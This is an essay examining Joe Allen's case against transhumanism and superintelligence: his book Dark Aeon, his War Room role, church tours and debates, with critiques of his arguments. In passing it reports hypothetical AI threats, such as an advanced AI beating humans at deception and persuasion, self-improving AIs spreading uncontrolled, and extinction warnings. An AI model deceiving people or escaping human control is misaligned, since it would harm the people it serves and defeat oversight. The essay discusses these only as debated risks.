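# Joe Allen's Case against Transhumanism and Superintelligence

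## Who is Joe Allen, and what is transhumanism?

Joe Allen is an American writer and speaker who became known as the transhumanism editor of *War Room*, the political programme hosted by Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former White House chief strategist. Allen argues that the drive to merge people with machines, and to build AI far more capable than humans, is a rival religion backed by corporate and military power. He says its promoters are forcing it on a public that never agreed to it.

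Gold observed in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, a 2026 CNN report, that this was a niche worry a few years ago. In February 2026, Time featured Allen in *The People vs. AI*, its cover story on the backlash against AI. "I sound less crazy now," Allen told CNN a month later.

### From the arena to War Room

For years Allen worked as a rigger, setting up lighting and sound systems for rock, country, rap, classical and cage-fighting tours, according to the biography in Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Between jobs, Allen studied religion and science at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, and at Boston University, according to a contributor's note in The American Spectator. Allen's master's degree at Boston covered how cognitive science and human evolution bear on religion. This training is unusual for a critic of technology, and it helps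 explain why Allen so often discusses AI as an object of worship more than as a product.

When the pandemic emptied the arenas, Allen took to the road and wrote about the dangers of new technology for The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, and other outlets. His articles have also appeared in Chronicles, a journal of the traditionalist right; Salvo, a Christian magazine on science and culture; Parabola, which covers myth and spiritual traditions; and the trade journal of the entertainment technology industry.

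Allen first appeared on Bannon's *War Room* in 2021 and soon had a regular post there. Salvo's *The Theocracy of Machines* directs readers to an example of his work for the programme, a piece on the "transhumanist vision" of Elon Musk and the Canadian musician Grimes. Allen was already a Salvo columnist when it was published.

The pandemic did more than put a rigger out of work. It also soured many of Trump's supporters on technology companies and on the experts allied with them, and so it prepared Allen's audience. When Wright (2025), in *The MAGA Case Against AI Accelerationism*, talked with Allen for an hour, some thirteen minutes went on how Covid had set off that backlash. (MAGA, from "Make America Great Again", is the usual name for Trump's movement.)

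Allen's book, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2023), came out on 29 August and runs to 504 pages. War Room Books, an imprint of Skyhorse, published it with a foreword by Bannon. The book therefore had the brand and ready-made audience of Allen's employer, which largely explains how a long work on techno-religion found its readers. Four days before publication, The Federalist's *Joe Allen On The 'Dark Aeon' Of Transhumanism* (2023) introduced him as a producer and editor for *War Room*. Other outlets have called him a "correspondent", "tech editor" or "transhumanism editor", apparently for much the same job.

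Allen most likely left that job in January or February 2026. A podcast in January still called him the programme's tech editor. In March, Spitfire News called him a "former correspondent" and relayed Time's February report that he had left after five years to help start Humans First, a group that campaigns against the big AI companies. Later reports agree with this timing. He seems to have left on good terms, since he was back on *War Room* within weeks to promote the new group and Bannon kept praising him to reporters.

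### Four terms, and Allen's own use of one

Transhumanism usually means the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. In an extreme example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018 to join the waiting list of a start-up called Nectome. It offered to preserve people's brains, through a procedure that a co-founder described as "100 percent fatal", in the hope that someone could later upload their minds to a computer.

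In *Neuralink, Mind Uploads, And Digital Gods*, Darrouzet (2026) takes the deposit as a sign of the faith behind ChatGPT. A place in a queue is weak evidence for that, but Altman has also said that he assumes his brain "will be uploaded to the cloud", which is a plain statement of the transhumanist hope.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A single system could keep a firm's books, draft its contracts and plan its chemists' experiments, without anyone building a separate program for each job.

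Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Musk has called it "basically a digital God". Truthdig's *Machine Learning MAGA* describes the way many people expect it to arrive. An AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one again, until the result is far more capable than the humans who built the first. Such a system might almost immediately find a cure for a disease that thousands of researchers had studied for decades.

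The Singularity is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's name for a predicted point, about 2045, when machine intelligence vastly exceeds human intelligence and people merge with it. Afterward, people might do part of their thinking on hardware connected to their brains. They might also gain new senses; Truthdig mentions echolocation, which bats use to navigate.

None of these ideas entails the others. A company could build AGI to sell office software with no interest in changing anyone's brain, and a person who wants a longer life or a better memory may expect nothing from superintelligence. Allen's case depends on the ideas occurring together in practice, and the argument that they do is mostly about who is building AI. Allen told Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* that transhumanism is all too common among the Silicon Valley leaders who drive the AI boom.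 Altman fits the description, as does Musk, who owns both an AI company and a company that makes brain implants. They are only two executives, but it would be hard to name two with more influence over the industry.

Allen defines transhumanism both narrowly and broadly. Blaze Media reported that when Nicole Shanahan, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s running mate in the 2024 presidential campaign, asked him for a definition on her podcast, he called it a drive or quest "to use science and technology to go beyond the human". Few transhumanists would object to that. In *Dark Aeon*, he defines it more broadly as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". Allen writes that this merger now "consists of billions using smartphones", with wiring brains directly to AI systems to come later.

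The usual definition of transhumanism covers people who hold a certain opinion, but the book defines it as a process that people can be part of without having any opinion about it. By the book's definition, a grandmother who sleeps with her phone beside the bed is already some way into the merger, though she is not a transhumanist in the ordinary sense. Allen can therefore say that technology companies are drawing people in without their consent, which would make little sense if transhumanism were only a creed that people chose to join.

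With a definition this broad, however, it is not obvious why a smartphone counts as a first stage of merging with machines but a landline or a pocket calculator does not. A transhumanist can reply that people have always thought with the help of tools and have stayed human. Allen needs a line between using a tool and merging with it, and in the talks he seems to draw it at reverence. According to Gold, Allen objects to seeing AI as a god that knows better than humans what is good and true, not to modern technology itself. That distinction is real, but most of those billions of smartphone users do not revere their phones, so it is unclear that a line drawn at reverence would count them as merging with machines, as the book does.

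### Populists and investors

A nationalist political programme is a strange home for a transhumanism editor. The explanation lies in a quarrel inside Trump's coalition.

The populist right sets ordinary citizens against elites, and it counts the technology billionaires around Trump among the elites. The accelerationists oppose the populists and want AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits. Transformer names the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan among them, and reports that many in this camp hold or have held roles in the administration. The dispute dates back at least to the start of Trump's second term. Inskeep (2025) interviewed Bannon for NPR in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* in the days before the inauguration, when billionaires already surrounded the incoming president.

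The investors have mostly gotten the policies they wanted. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the prevailing view in the White House is that light regulation, with most state AI laws removed, will keep America ahead of its rivals. The populists have pushed back, and in May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve the most powerful models before companies release them. The administration's position may be shifting. By the summer, Sacks had stepped back to an advisory position, Krishnan had left, and the administration had put export controls on models it considered dangerous.

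Bannon did not come to the subject late. For years he was one of the few voices on the right against unchecked AI, according to an ABC News report that Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy* quotes. His reasons are partly economic. AI could "crush the working class", he told ABC, in remarks that AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns* passes on, and Trump's enthusiasm for it would cost Republicans the elections of 2026 and 2028. He calls the arrangement between government and the AI companies "corporatism and crony capitalism". (Raw Story and AlterNet are left-leaning outlets with an obvious appetite for a MAGA civil war, but the quotations are ABC's.)

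The other reason is closer to Allen's. Bannon abhors what he calls "Homo sapien plus", the enhanced human that transhumanists hope for. He also expects future generations to judge his movement on this issue. "Even more than the age of Trump," he said, the MAGA base "will be known for this." That gave him a reason to want someone on his programme who had read the transhumanists, as Allen had.

It is unclear how much of the right the populists speak for. In June 2025, Allen gave an unflattering description of the conservative audience in Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025). He said that fringe figures such as the broadcaster Alex Jones take the Singularity "entirely too seriously", while "normie-con" people at the other end neither know nor care about the technology.

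Polls since then suggest a good deal of unease about AI in both parties. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Another poll, from the AI Policy Institute, found that 77% of Republicans favoured regulatory guardrails. In June 2026, however, Pew found that 61% of Republicans lacked confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Bannon and Allen's concern about AI is therefore widely shared in their party, but Republicans may not trust regulation to address it.

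The two factions met on a stage in Dallas in September 2026, when Allen debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Palantir, which sells surveillance technology. Lonsdale presented AI as another frontier technology that would make America richer, like the railroads, the Wright brothers' flights at Kitty Hawk and the Boeing 747. He suggested that Chinese "psyops" were behind the complaints. Allen called data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants", redirecting the crowd's feelings about the border towards computers. He also objected that billionaires had made the decisions and that "we were not consulted."

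Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, thought that Allen dominated. The hard-right crowd may have helped him, but it was still surprising that his opponent, a co-founder of Palantir, spent most of an evening among conservatives on the defensive. Allen's remedy was intervention by "big daddy gummint", a phrase American conservatives have rarely used with approval.

### Taking the message to churches

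Allen spoke to many smaller audiences before he reached the Dallas stage. In the autumn of 2025 Bannon told ABC News that he had instructed Allen, "I want you to go to every church that asks you." He also wanted Allen to visit MAGA gatherings and meetings of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, so that the base would hear about AI early. Bannon thought Allen was "perfect for that audience", and told CNN this was because of his background in theology, his Southern mannerisms and his ability to connect with a crowd.

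Gold watched one of these visits in March 2026 at First Baptist Church in Dallas, which has about 16,000 congregants and a pastor who has long been an ally of Trump. Allen told several hundred people that the "tech elite" meant to replace God with the "religion of AI". He also said that AI "uses you" and preys on children, "masked by the innocence" of a screen.

One of Allen's slides showed the faces of AI executives on the tentacles of a shoggoth, a monster from the horror writer H.P. Lovecraft. Engineers had already used the creature as a joke about how little anyone understands the inner workings of AI models, so Allen was turning the industry's own image against it. His case appeals directly to Christians because transhumanism, as he presents it, claims that human invention can supersede God's creation.

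It is harder to tell whether the congregation absorbed the theology. Elizabeth Gomez Crocker, who described herself to CNN as "Trumpy", wanted AI development to slow down so that researchers could learn more, and she was worried about jobs. One interview proves little about several hundred people, but her worry about jobs does not depend on religion or on any view about the Singularity. Allen assured the sceptics in the room, and anyone who did not want to live this way, that they were "not alone", which could also hearten a listener who thought of AI as a machine that might take her job.

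## Why does "Dark Aeon" call transhumanism a religion and a war on humanity?

Allen was attacking transhumanism as a false religion before he had an audience of churchgoers. He told The Federalist's radio programme in 2023 that Bannon approached him after reading his article on digital immortality. That was almost certainly The Federalist's *Transhumanists Aim To Replace God With Machines Through Digital Immortality* (2021), in which Allen mocked the Russian transhumanist Alexey Turchin. Turchin records all his conversations, and wears a headset that picks up his brain waves while he makes art, in the hope that a future AI will use the records to resurrect him. Allen wrote "Maybe we can fill the potholes in the road while we're at it" in response to Turchin's proposal to surround the sun with solar panels, which would supply the large amount of electricity a digital afterlife would need.

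Allen called himself a "quaint heathen" in that article, and he didn't much mind what people like Turchin did with their own brains. He considered their delusions "only a problem to the extent we're forced to participate", but he thought the coercion had already begun.

### From lost faith to Cyborg Theocracy

Allen made the religious argument most clearly in *Techno-Religion Will Snare the Unbeliever*, an essay published in The American Spectator in 2024, some months after the book. He says traditional religions place minds such as God, angels and buddhas above the human mind. Those religions have lost ground in rich countries, especially among the young. Guillaume Verdon, the coder who started the "effective accelerationist" movement, says their decline left a "religion-shaped void", and he wants techno-optimism to fill it.

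People who don't believe in God can still believe in an evolutionary account of the world, which begins with atoms and in which nothing smarter than the human brain has yet appeared. AI could be something smarter that people can build and talk to. Allen writes that if there is no God and no aliens are coming to save us, "then we must create our own gods."

In a newsletter essay quoted by Mind Matters (2022), Allen called scientists and futurists the "unfrocked priests" of a techno-religion, who tend its god and pass on its answers. By 2024 he had added company executives as its saints and mission statements as its creeds. He warns that if enough people come to believe, everyone else will be "clinging to our Bibles and guns under a cyborg theocracy". By this he means a social order in which AI is the highest authority and its makers act as its priests. He may have borrowed the term, since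 *The Darkside of AI*, an Academy of Ideas video essay built around long quotations from *Dark Aeon*, credits it to a former Google employee.

"Dark Aeon" describes transhumanism as a creed: "Its mythos is science. Its ethos is calculation. Its salvific principle is technology." Allen also describes what happens to people who refuse the technology. Once everyone needs it to take part in society, "rejection is no longer an option", and the "legacy humans" who still hold out may get a reservation of their own. The idea of a reservation comes from Altman, who has suggested, apparently as a courtesy, an "exclusion zone" for people who don't want to merge with machines.

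The strongest part of Allen's argument concerns people's ability to refuse, and it doesn't depend on his theology. In an interview with the podcast Hearts of Oak (2023), he asked how a person who rejects digital currency will buy anything when everybody else uses it. He also pointed out that truckers can blockade a capital only while they drive their own trucks, because whoever runs a fleet of self-driving trucks can end the protest by flipping a switch.

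The step from unbelief to machine gods is much weaker. Plenty of atheists feel no void, and few of those who do have turned to AI for worship. Allen predicted in 2024 that the masses would be praying to AI gods "before long". VoegelinView's *Technological Religions* describes two groups that fit the prediction, but both are very small. Way of the Future, an AI church, closed in 2021 and reopened in 2023, when its founder, Anthony Levandowski, claimed that several thousand people were interested. Theta Noir awaits the arrival of MENA, a "polymorphic superorganism born of code".

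### Sophia and her monster

An aeon is an age, and Allen uses the title to predict a dark one. The Gnostics, who belonged to religious movements of the early Christian centuries, also used the word for a divine being. Allen retold the story of one such Aeon, Sophia, in a 2023 essay for Chronicles. She strays from the eternal light into the outer darkness and gives birth to a deformed, half-blind creature who takes himself for God and makes our world. Allen thinks that we, his offspring, are now repeating the mistake by making half-blind gods of our own.

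Sophia is also the name of a humanoid robot that received honorary citizenship from Saudi Arabia in 2017. Its software came from Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Allen says the robot is named after the Aeon. The name gave him a good emblem for his argument, but it is poor evidence of anyone's religious beliefs, since *sophia* is also the ordinary Greek word for wisdom.

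Allen sees transhumanism as related to Gnosticism but distinct from it, and calls it "an inversion of an inversion". The Gnostics turned the biblical story upside down, making the creator a blunderer and salvation an escape from matter. Transhumanists agree that the material world is badly made, but they want to rebuild it with machines and gene editing, whereas the Gnostics looked inward.

The myth also helps explain an awkward phrase in the publisher's description of Allen's book, "good people constructing a digital abomination", since Sophia never meant to produce a monster. In the book, Allen admits that he likes a lot of transhumanists. He told Hearts of Oak that what is happening is "worse than a conspiracy", because ambition and the lust for power exist everywhere and technology feeds them. If someone destroyed the World Economic Forum today, he said, the work would go on in Silicon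 Valley, and if Silicon Valley were destroyed too, in Shenzhen.

No single person leads the war in the subtitle. Allen told Hearts of Oak that he meant two things by it. Some transhumanists want to change people until they are no longer recognisably human, which he counts as a war on what it means to be human. Others expect machines to replace people altogether, and a few of them look forward to it. "War" fairly describes the hopes of those who welcome replacement, but applying it to the first group assumes what Allen has to prove, that a person with a better memory or a longer life has lost something essential.

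### Do the quotations show a creed?

Much of Allen's evidence consists of remarks by famous technologists, some of whom were joking. When asked whether God exists, Kurzweil likes to answer "Not yet." Andreessen ended his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" with a list of "patron saints" that includes the economist Thomas Sowell, but he describes his own beliefs as "materialist" and probably didn't mean "saints" literally. The technologists' plans are better evidence for Allen than their religious vocabulary. The manifesto promises a far superior way "of being" as well as of living, and Kurzweil is entirely serious about merging with machines.

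Altman's remark about religion dates from 2013, two years before he co-founded OpenAI. He shared a saying that the most successful people create religions, and added that the best founders are on a mission to build something like one and that a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it. The American Spectator essay treats this as cynicism, and it may well be, but Altman was talking about start-ups in general. The remark suggests that he understood how devotion can be useful, but we can't tell from it whether he worships AI.

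In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge", Altman wrote that humans will either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or "we can figure out what a successful merge looks like". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.) He hoped to avoid the first outcome and thought a merge was probably the best one available. Critics also like to quote the bootloader line without the second half of the sentence, which makes it read as a prediction.

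This does little to defend Altman, the head of OpenAI, against Allen, who equates the merge with transhumanism. Altman even wrote that the merge had already started, because people were following instructions from their phones. He made this point six years before *Dark Aeon* did.

Musk is harder to excuse. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped people were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI read the post similarly. Musk posts often and did not say that people should die out, but he described a future that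 might contain no people and called it success.

Of these men, Verdon comes closest to saying that they share a creed, since he calls his movement a "meta-religion" and "a form of spirituality". But he founded it to fight the effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to do good and whose movement funds much of the work on AI risk. Allen compares the two camps to Lutherans and Anglicans, and the older transhumanists to Catholics. This comparison concedes that the camps are divided, but it understates how deeply. Lutherans and Anglicans agree about who God is, while these camps disagree about whether building a superintelligence will save everyone or kill everyone.

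Scholars have still found the religious reading useful. Horváth and Lovász, in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, argue that transhumanism is a religion. They follow the psychologist William James in treating religion as a set of experiences that shape a person's identity, such as a feeling of transcendence or access to hidden knowledge. This definition is broad enough that it might also cover mountaineering. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, makes a more modest claim, which a transhumanist can accept without embarrassment. People have always longed to transform their bodies and societies, he writes, and before the Enlightenment they could express this longing only through magic, spiritual practices and hopes of a coming paradise.

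Allen has an answer to the charge that he quotes only a handful of leaders. He writes that the average consumer may not believe any of it, "but that hardly matters", because the people selling the future do. This is a good defense of his claim about power, since a priesthood is always small, but it doesn't support his claim that a new religion is sweeping the public.

### What is left for an unbeliever?

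In the 2024 essay, Allen considers the idea that people without a God must build one, and replies, "The problem is that God does exist." Readers who disagree have no reason to accept the part of his case that depends on idolatry, because calling something a false god assumes there is a true one. They can judge a very capable AI only by what it does and who controls it.

An atheist can still object to a few executives remaking the species without asking, and can still fear a machine whose answers nobody can question. Allen made roughly this case in 2021, when he was a heathen. By 2023 he was calling himself a Christian, but reluctantly, because he said he was too much of an "asshole" to go around waving a cross. In his book that year he still recommended "a church, a temple, a synagogue, a mosque, or a pagan tree", which suggests he cares more about people having something above the machine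 than about what it is.

An unbeliever will struggle to share Allen's confidence about where to stop altering human nature. There is a reason to leave it as it is if God made it, but if evolution produced it without a plan, along with flaws such as back pain, opponents have to argue against each change separately.

### Covid-19, vaccines and "globalists"

Allen discusses the pandemic throughout the book. A hostile reviewer on Goodreads counted 113 mentions of Covid and 97 of words beginning with "vaxx". Allen describes people cut off from public places while "every social interaction was to be mediated by technology" and new gadgets flooded the market. Lockdowns did move school, work and church onto screens, and technology companies made a lot of money from it. But "was to be" implies that somebody intended this result. Governments' need to respond to a contagious disease is a simpler explanation,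 and the schools and churches later reopened.

Allen is less extreme about vaccines than some of his audience. He told Hearts of Oak that the scare about nanobots in the vaccine had come to nothing, and that many of the stories about vaccine injuries were "hooey". He also said that the damage the vaccines had done "cannot be argued against", and mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The mRNA vaccines do cause myocarditis, rarely and mostly in young men, but they also prevented millions of deaths. "Dark Aeon" calls reports of side effects "widely ignored", but health agencies used such reports to identify the myocarditis risk and then warned doctors about it.

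Allen also treats the mRNA vaccine as an early transhumanist product. The industry has encouraged this view, as when Moderna's chief medical officer spoke of hacking "the software of life". But the mRNA in a vaccine breaks down within days and does not change a person's DNA. It prompts a normal immune response, as vaccines have done since the one for smallpox.

Allen's argument about compulsion is stronger. Many governments and employers penalized people for refusing a new technology by shutting the unvaccinated out of public places or jobs, and Allen tells his listeners that the pandemic was good practice in saying no. But the comparison with brain implants is limited, because refusing an implant doesn't expose anyone else to infection. The book also warns that governments might one day use fear of deadly AI to restrict freedom. That is quite plausible, and a reader can believe it without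 accepting Allen's suggestion that governments have already used Covid-19 and climate change this way.

The publisher's description uses the name "globalists" for visionaries "from Silicon Valley to China". The usual example is Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, who holds an annual meeting of executives and politicians at Davos. As Claremont Review of Books notes, Schwab published *COVID: The Great Reset* in July 2020, a few months into the pandemic. He plainly saw an opportunity in the pandemic, but that doesn't show that he planned it or that governments take orders from him.

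Allen knows that the label fits badly. In a passage that the host of The Federalist's programme read aloud, he writes that transhumanism is "not purely globalist, leftist, or secularist", and that nationalists, libertarians and religious fundamentalists have embraced its technologies too. He describes Andreessen, for example, as an American nationalist. Yet the book also has a passage on "The Greater Replacement", a play on the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. Allen shouldn't have used that name, since he says that there is no conspiracy.

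The same Goodreads reviewer checked one of the book's quotations against its source, *The Social Organism*. Allen presents a passage by Oliver Luckett, one of its authors, as a "genocidal metaphor". In the original, which the reviewer quotes, Luckett compares the slogan "Black Lives Matter" to HIV because both spread and mutate so well, and he means it as praise. One bad quotation does not discredit a book with long endnotes, but it matters because Allen told Hearts of Oak that he included the notes so that nobody could accuse him of making things up.

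### "Uncle Ted" and the flip phone

Ted Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley, killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*. He targeted scientists and leaders in the technology industries. Allen came across Kaczynski's manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", on a community college computer in the late 1990s. In *Dark Aeon*, he uses a nickname that is ugly for a murderer, even as a joke: "Uncle Ted made more sense than any peacenik or techie cares to admit."

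Other writers also agree with parts of Kaczynski's manifesto. In *The Unabomber Was Right*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly accepts Kaczynski's claim that technology behaves as a single system with an agenda of its own, though he is enthusiastic about that system. Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who defend human enhancement, have come to share some of Kaczynski's worries. Kaczynski's influence on Allen is clearest when Allen talks about his fellow conservatives. Kaczynski called conservatives fools for mourning traditional values while cheering on technological progress, and Allen told Hearts of Oak that conservatives are deluded in thinking they can go "just this far and no further".

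Allen disagrees with Kaczynski about violence. Near the end of the book, he writes that he does not want readers to "smash up machines like a lunatic", because "physical attacks don't target the real enemy, which lurks in the soul". This is an oddly tactical argument against violence. He gave a better one in the Hearts of Oak interview, where he said that the core of Jesus's message was forgiveness and turning the other cheek.

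The appendix, "My 55-Point Plan to Stay Human", is much milder than the book's talk of war. In it, Allen advises readers to say hello to their neighbours and buy a flip phone, although he also insists on secure borders. Even the Goodreads reviewer, who hated the book, thought much of the plan "not unreasonable". The advice is sensible for someone who scrolls too much, but it does little about the problem Allen describes, because a person with a flip phone still can't clock in at a job that requires an app.

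### The transhumanists answer

On 15 October 2023 Allen debated three transhumanists at an online event held by Humanity+, the movement's best-known organisation. The publicity called him Bannon's "anti-transhumanist attack dog". His opponents were Natasha Vita-More, who runs Humanity+ and wrote a *Transhumanist Manifesto*; Max More, the philosopher who founded the Extropy Institute; and Nell Watson, who lectures on machine intelligence.

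The hosts' announcement, Humanity Plus' *Philosophy* (2023), objects to critics' repeated talk of gods and traces transhumanism to the Renaissance, the Enlightenment and the academic study of the future. It calls technology a tool that "does not have to be worshipped like a religion to be useful". Allen's favourite counter-evidence is More's 1989 essay "In Praise of the Devil", which casts Lucifer as the embodiment of reason, though Allen concedes that it may be tongue-in-cheek. The essay is weak evidence that transhumanism is a religion, because More's Lucifer opposes the dogma of God "and all other dogmas".

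More's stronger argument concerns the number of people who die. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports a later discussion in which he stressed the risk of *not* using AGI, because AGI might prevent ageing from killing everyone now alive. Allen's arguments do not really answer this. He has a good objection to mind uploading, which even an atheist can accept: the digital double may live on while the original person withers and dies. But a drug that slowed ageing would involve no double. Allen's case against such a drug rests mainly on his faith, which will not persuade someone who expects nothing after death.

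Allen's argument about choice is stronger. Transhumanists defend what More calls "morphological freedom", the right to alter one's own body or to leave it alone. Allen replies that the right to leave it alone won't survive competition. He accepts that a brain implant is an obvious benefit to a paralysed patient who cannot speak, and he told The Federalist's programme that every technology he has written about has some upside. But Musk and Tom Oxley, the head of the implant company Synchron, have said they want to move on from healing patients to enhancing healthy people. Once enough competitors have the implant, going without one becomes a disadvantage, much as going without a smartphone is now. Allen suggests asking whether the users of any new device get more out of it than its makers do.

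A transhumanist could answer that this is an argument for protecting people who refuse, with laws if necessary, and that banning the implant would also take away the patient's choice. Allen said on the same programme that most such decisions in America would fall to consumers. That is close to his opponents' position and hard to reconcile with his warnings that consumers will have no real choice.

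### The same target from the left

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, attack many of the same people as Allen. They call the ideology TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) gives Torres's description of these as a "bundle" of overlapping ideologies. Torres also calls the bundle a religion and argues that its tiny number of believers have enormous power over everyone else's future, a view close to Allen's.

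The two cases also share a weakness. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative when the beliefs it covers are so loosely connected. Torres claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want a superintelligence to take over, which is probably true of most of them, though no one has surveyed them all.

Allen told Hearts of Oak that a true liberal would find it very difficult to oppose transhumanism, because liberals reject the constraints of tradition and even of the body. But Torres and Gebru do oppose it, arguing that rich and powerful people are using AI to exploit existing inequalities and to revive eugenics, the project of breeding better humans. Allen worries about eugenics too, but he puts the merger with machines at the top of a long series of broken borders between nations, races and sexes, and most of the left does not want those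 borders back. Truthdig goes further and accuses the Christian traditionalists in Trump's movement, who make up Allen's church-hall audiences, of wanting a theocracy of their own.

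## Why does Allen oppose superintelligence while doubting the predictions about it?

Allen thinks the attempt to build superintelligence will do harm whether or not it succeeds. In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". In his newsletter essay "Faith-Based Futurism", Allen asked whether that meant ten years or twenty, and accused Altman of hedging. In the same essay, he treated the race to build superintelligence as a threat already under way.

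Allen thinks AI companies could end up with money and detailed records of their customers' lives even if superintelligence never arrives. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had recently said that a person's AI should remember everything about them. Allen says he sees the AI companies roughly as an atheist sees a megachurch. The atheist doesn't believe in the god, but can see that the church is real and collects money. A preacher can get rich from a god who doesn't exist, and a clever one can fake a few miracles to keep people coming. Allen is most bothered by the power the companies would have over what people believe.

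Allen cites the internet as a precedent. In the 1990s, some preachers warned of the Antichrist, and Hollywood made films about genocidal robots. Neither appeared, but within about a decade the internet had become an enormously profitable business that spied on its users.

If the predictions came true, or nearly true, people would share the world with machines that outthink them and that run cameras, robots and armed drones. Allen imagines a system that regards humans as fuel. Even if the machines stayed obedient, most people might have no say over them. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expected the most powerful computers to sit on army bases behind barbed wire and machine guns, and Allen compared these computers to temple idols.

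Allen also cites Heaven's Gate, a cult whose members killed themselves in 1997 because they believed a spacecraft behind the comet Hale-Bopp would collect them. He uses the cult to warn that people can be completely certain and still completely wrong. The deaths also support his claim that a false prophecy can do real damage, but they aren't evidence about whether superintelligence is coming. Anyone can test an AI system by giving it a problem to solve, whereas nobody could inspect the spacecraft. The megachurch comparison has the same limit, since a programmer soon finds out whether the code runs but a worshipper can't check whether a donation bought salvation.

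The argument also leaves out the outcome that transhumanists and investors hope for, in which superintelligence arrives, stays under control and cures many diseases. Allen can't claim that we lose either way until he explains what would be wrong with that outcome.

### Allen and the doomers

In *Dark Aeon*, Allen describes the dangers of advanced AI much as many AI-risk advocates do. In an extract that Academy of Ideas quotes, he says a sufficiently advanced AI "will blow humans away" at persuasion, deception, military strategy and almost anything else it is trained to do. If people let such AIs improve their own code, the AIs could "replicate and mutate like bacteria in an irradiated Petri dish". When one learned a skill, countless others would immediately have it too.

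But in the same book Allen calls himself "more agnostic than true believer" about whether any transhumanist dream will fully come true. He adds, "If a thousand shots miss, the one direct hit will be all that mattered." People buy fire insurance for a similar reason, without expecting a fire. But insurers have some idea of how often houses burn down, while Allen gives no odds. Without odds, his reasoning would count against any research that someone can imagine ending in disaster.

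The people Allen calls doomers are much more definite. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) gives the thesis of Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky as "If anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone on Earth will die." Allen told Transformer that he was never convinced AI would lead to collective ruin. He thinks the doomers exaggerate, but he found their warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on.

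Allen can consistently oppose superintelligence while doubting the predictions about it. Neighbours can campaign together against a chemical plant even if some fear an explosion and others object to the smell. But recruiting people with a warning you consider exaggerated is more awkward. Allen told Transformer that the task now is to wake people up to "false narratives, exaggerated narratives, manipulative narratives", and in 2024 he warned his readers about dystopian "bullshitters" as well as futurist salesmen.

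Allen used the warnings more carefully when he debated Lonsdale in Dallas on 9 September 2026. He said Americans have been told that AI will kill everyone, and "who says that? The people making it." He can make this point without sharing the fear, because a company that thinks its product might kill its customers owes them an explanation even if it is mistaken.

At least some of the people making the prediction seem sincere. *Trump Shrugs Off Warnings That AI Could Cause Human Extinction* (Gil, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that week and wrote that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, said Coxon was right. People don't usually quit a company to promote its products, so it is hard to dismiss all such warnings as hype, though a sincere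 researcher can still be wrong.

The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. His title could also summarize Allen's argument about the megachurch.

If somebody proved that a particular superintelligence was safe, many doomers would welcome it, because their objection is that nobody knows how to control such a machine. Allen would still object to people treating it as an authority. He also objects to AI tutors and chatbot companions, though they are far from able to kill everyone.

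### Harms that need no superintelligence

Allen calls one such harm the inverse singularity. In this reversal of Kurzweil's prediction, human intellect and creativity will collapse as people rely on AI for information. In the 2024 essay he describes how this might happen, with people first calling AI a tool, then a teacher, then a friend or lover, and many of them finally calling it God.

One can accept the first steps without accepting the last. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Will Superstupidity Be as Dangerous as Superintelligence* warns that "reliance may slip easily into dependence" when algorithms recommend what to do as well as find patterns. The contributor suggests that the real danger may be people who think and respond "like idle machines".

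People plausibly lose skills they stop using, but "collapse" is a much bigger claim, and it is as uncertain as the forecasts Allen mocks. It is also hard to reconcile with his doubts about AI, because people are unlikely to hand over their thinking to a machine that keeps getting things wrong. There is more reason to worry about dependence on AI as it improves.

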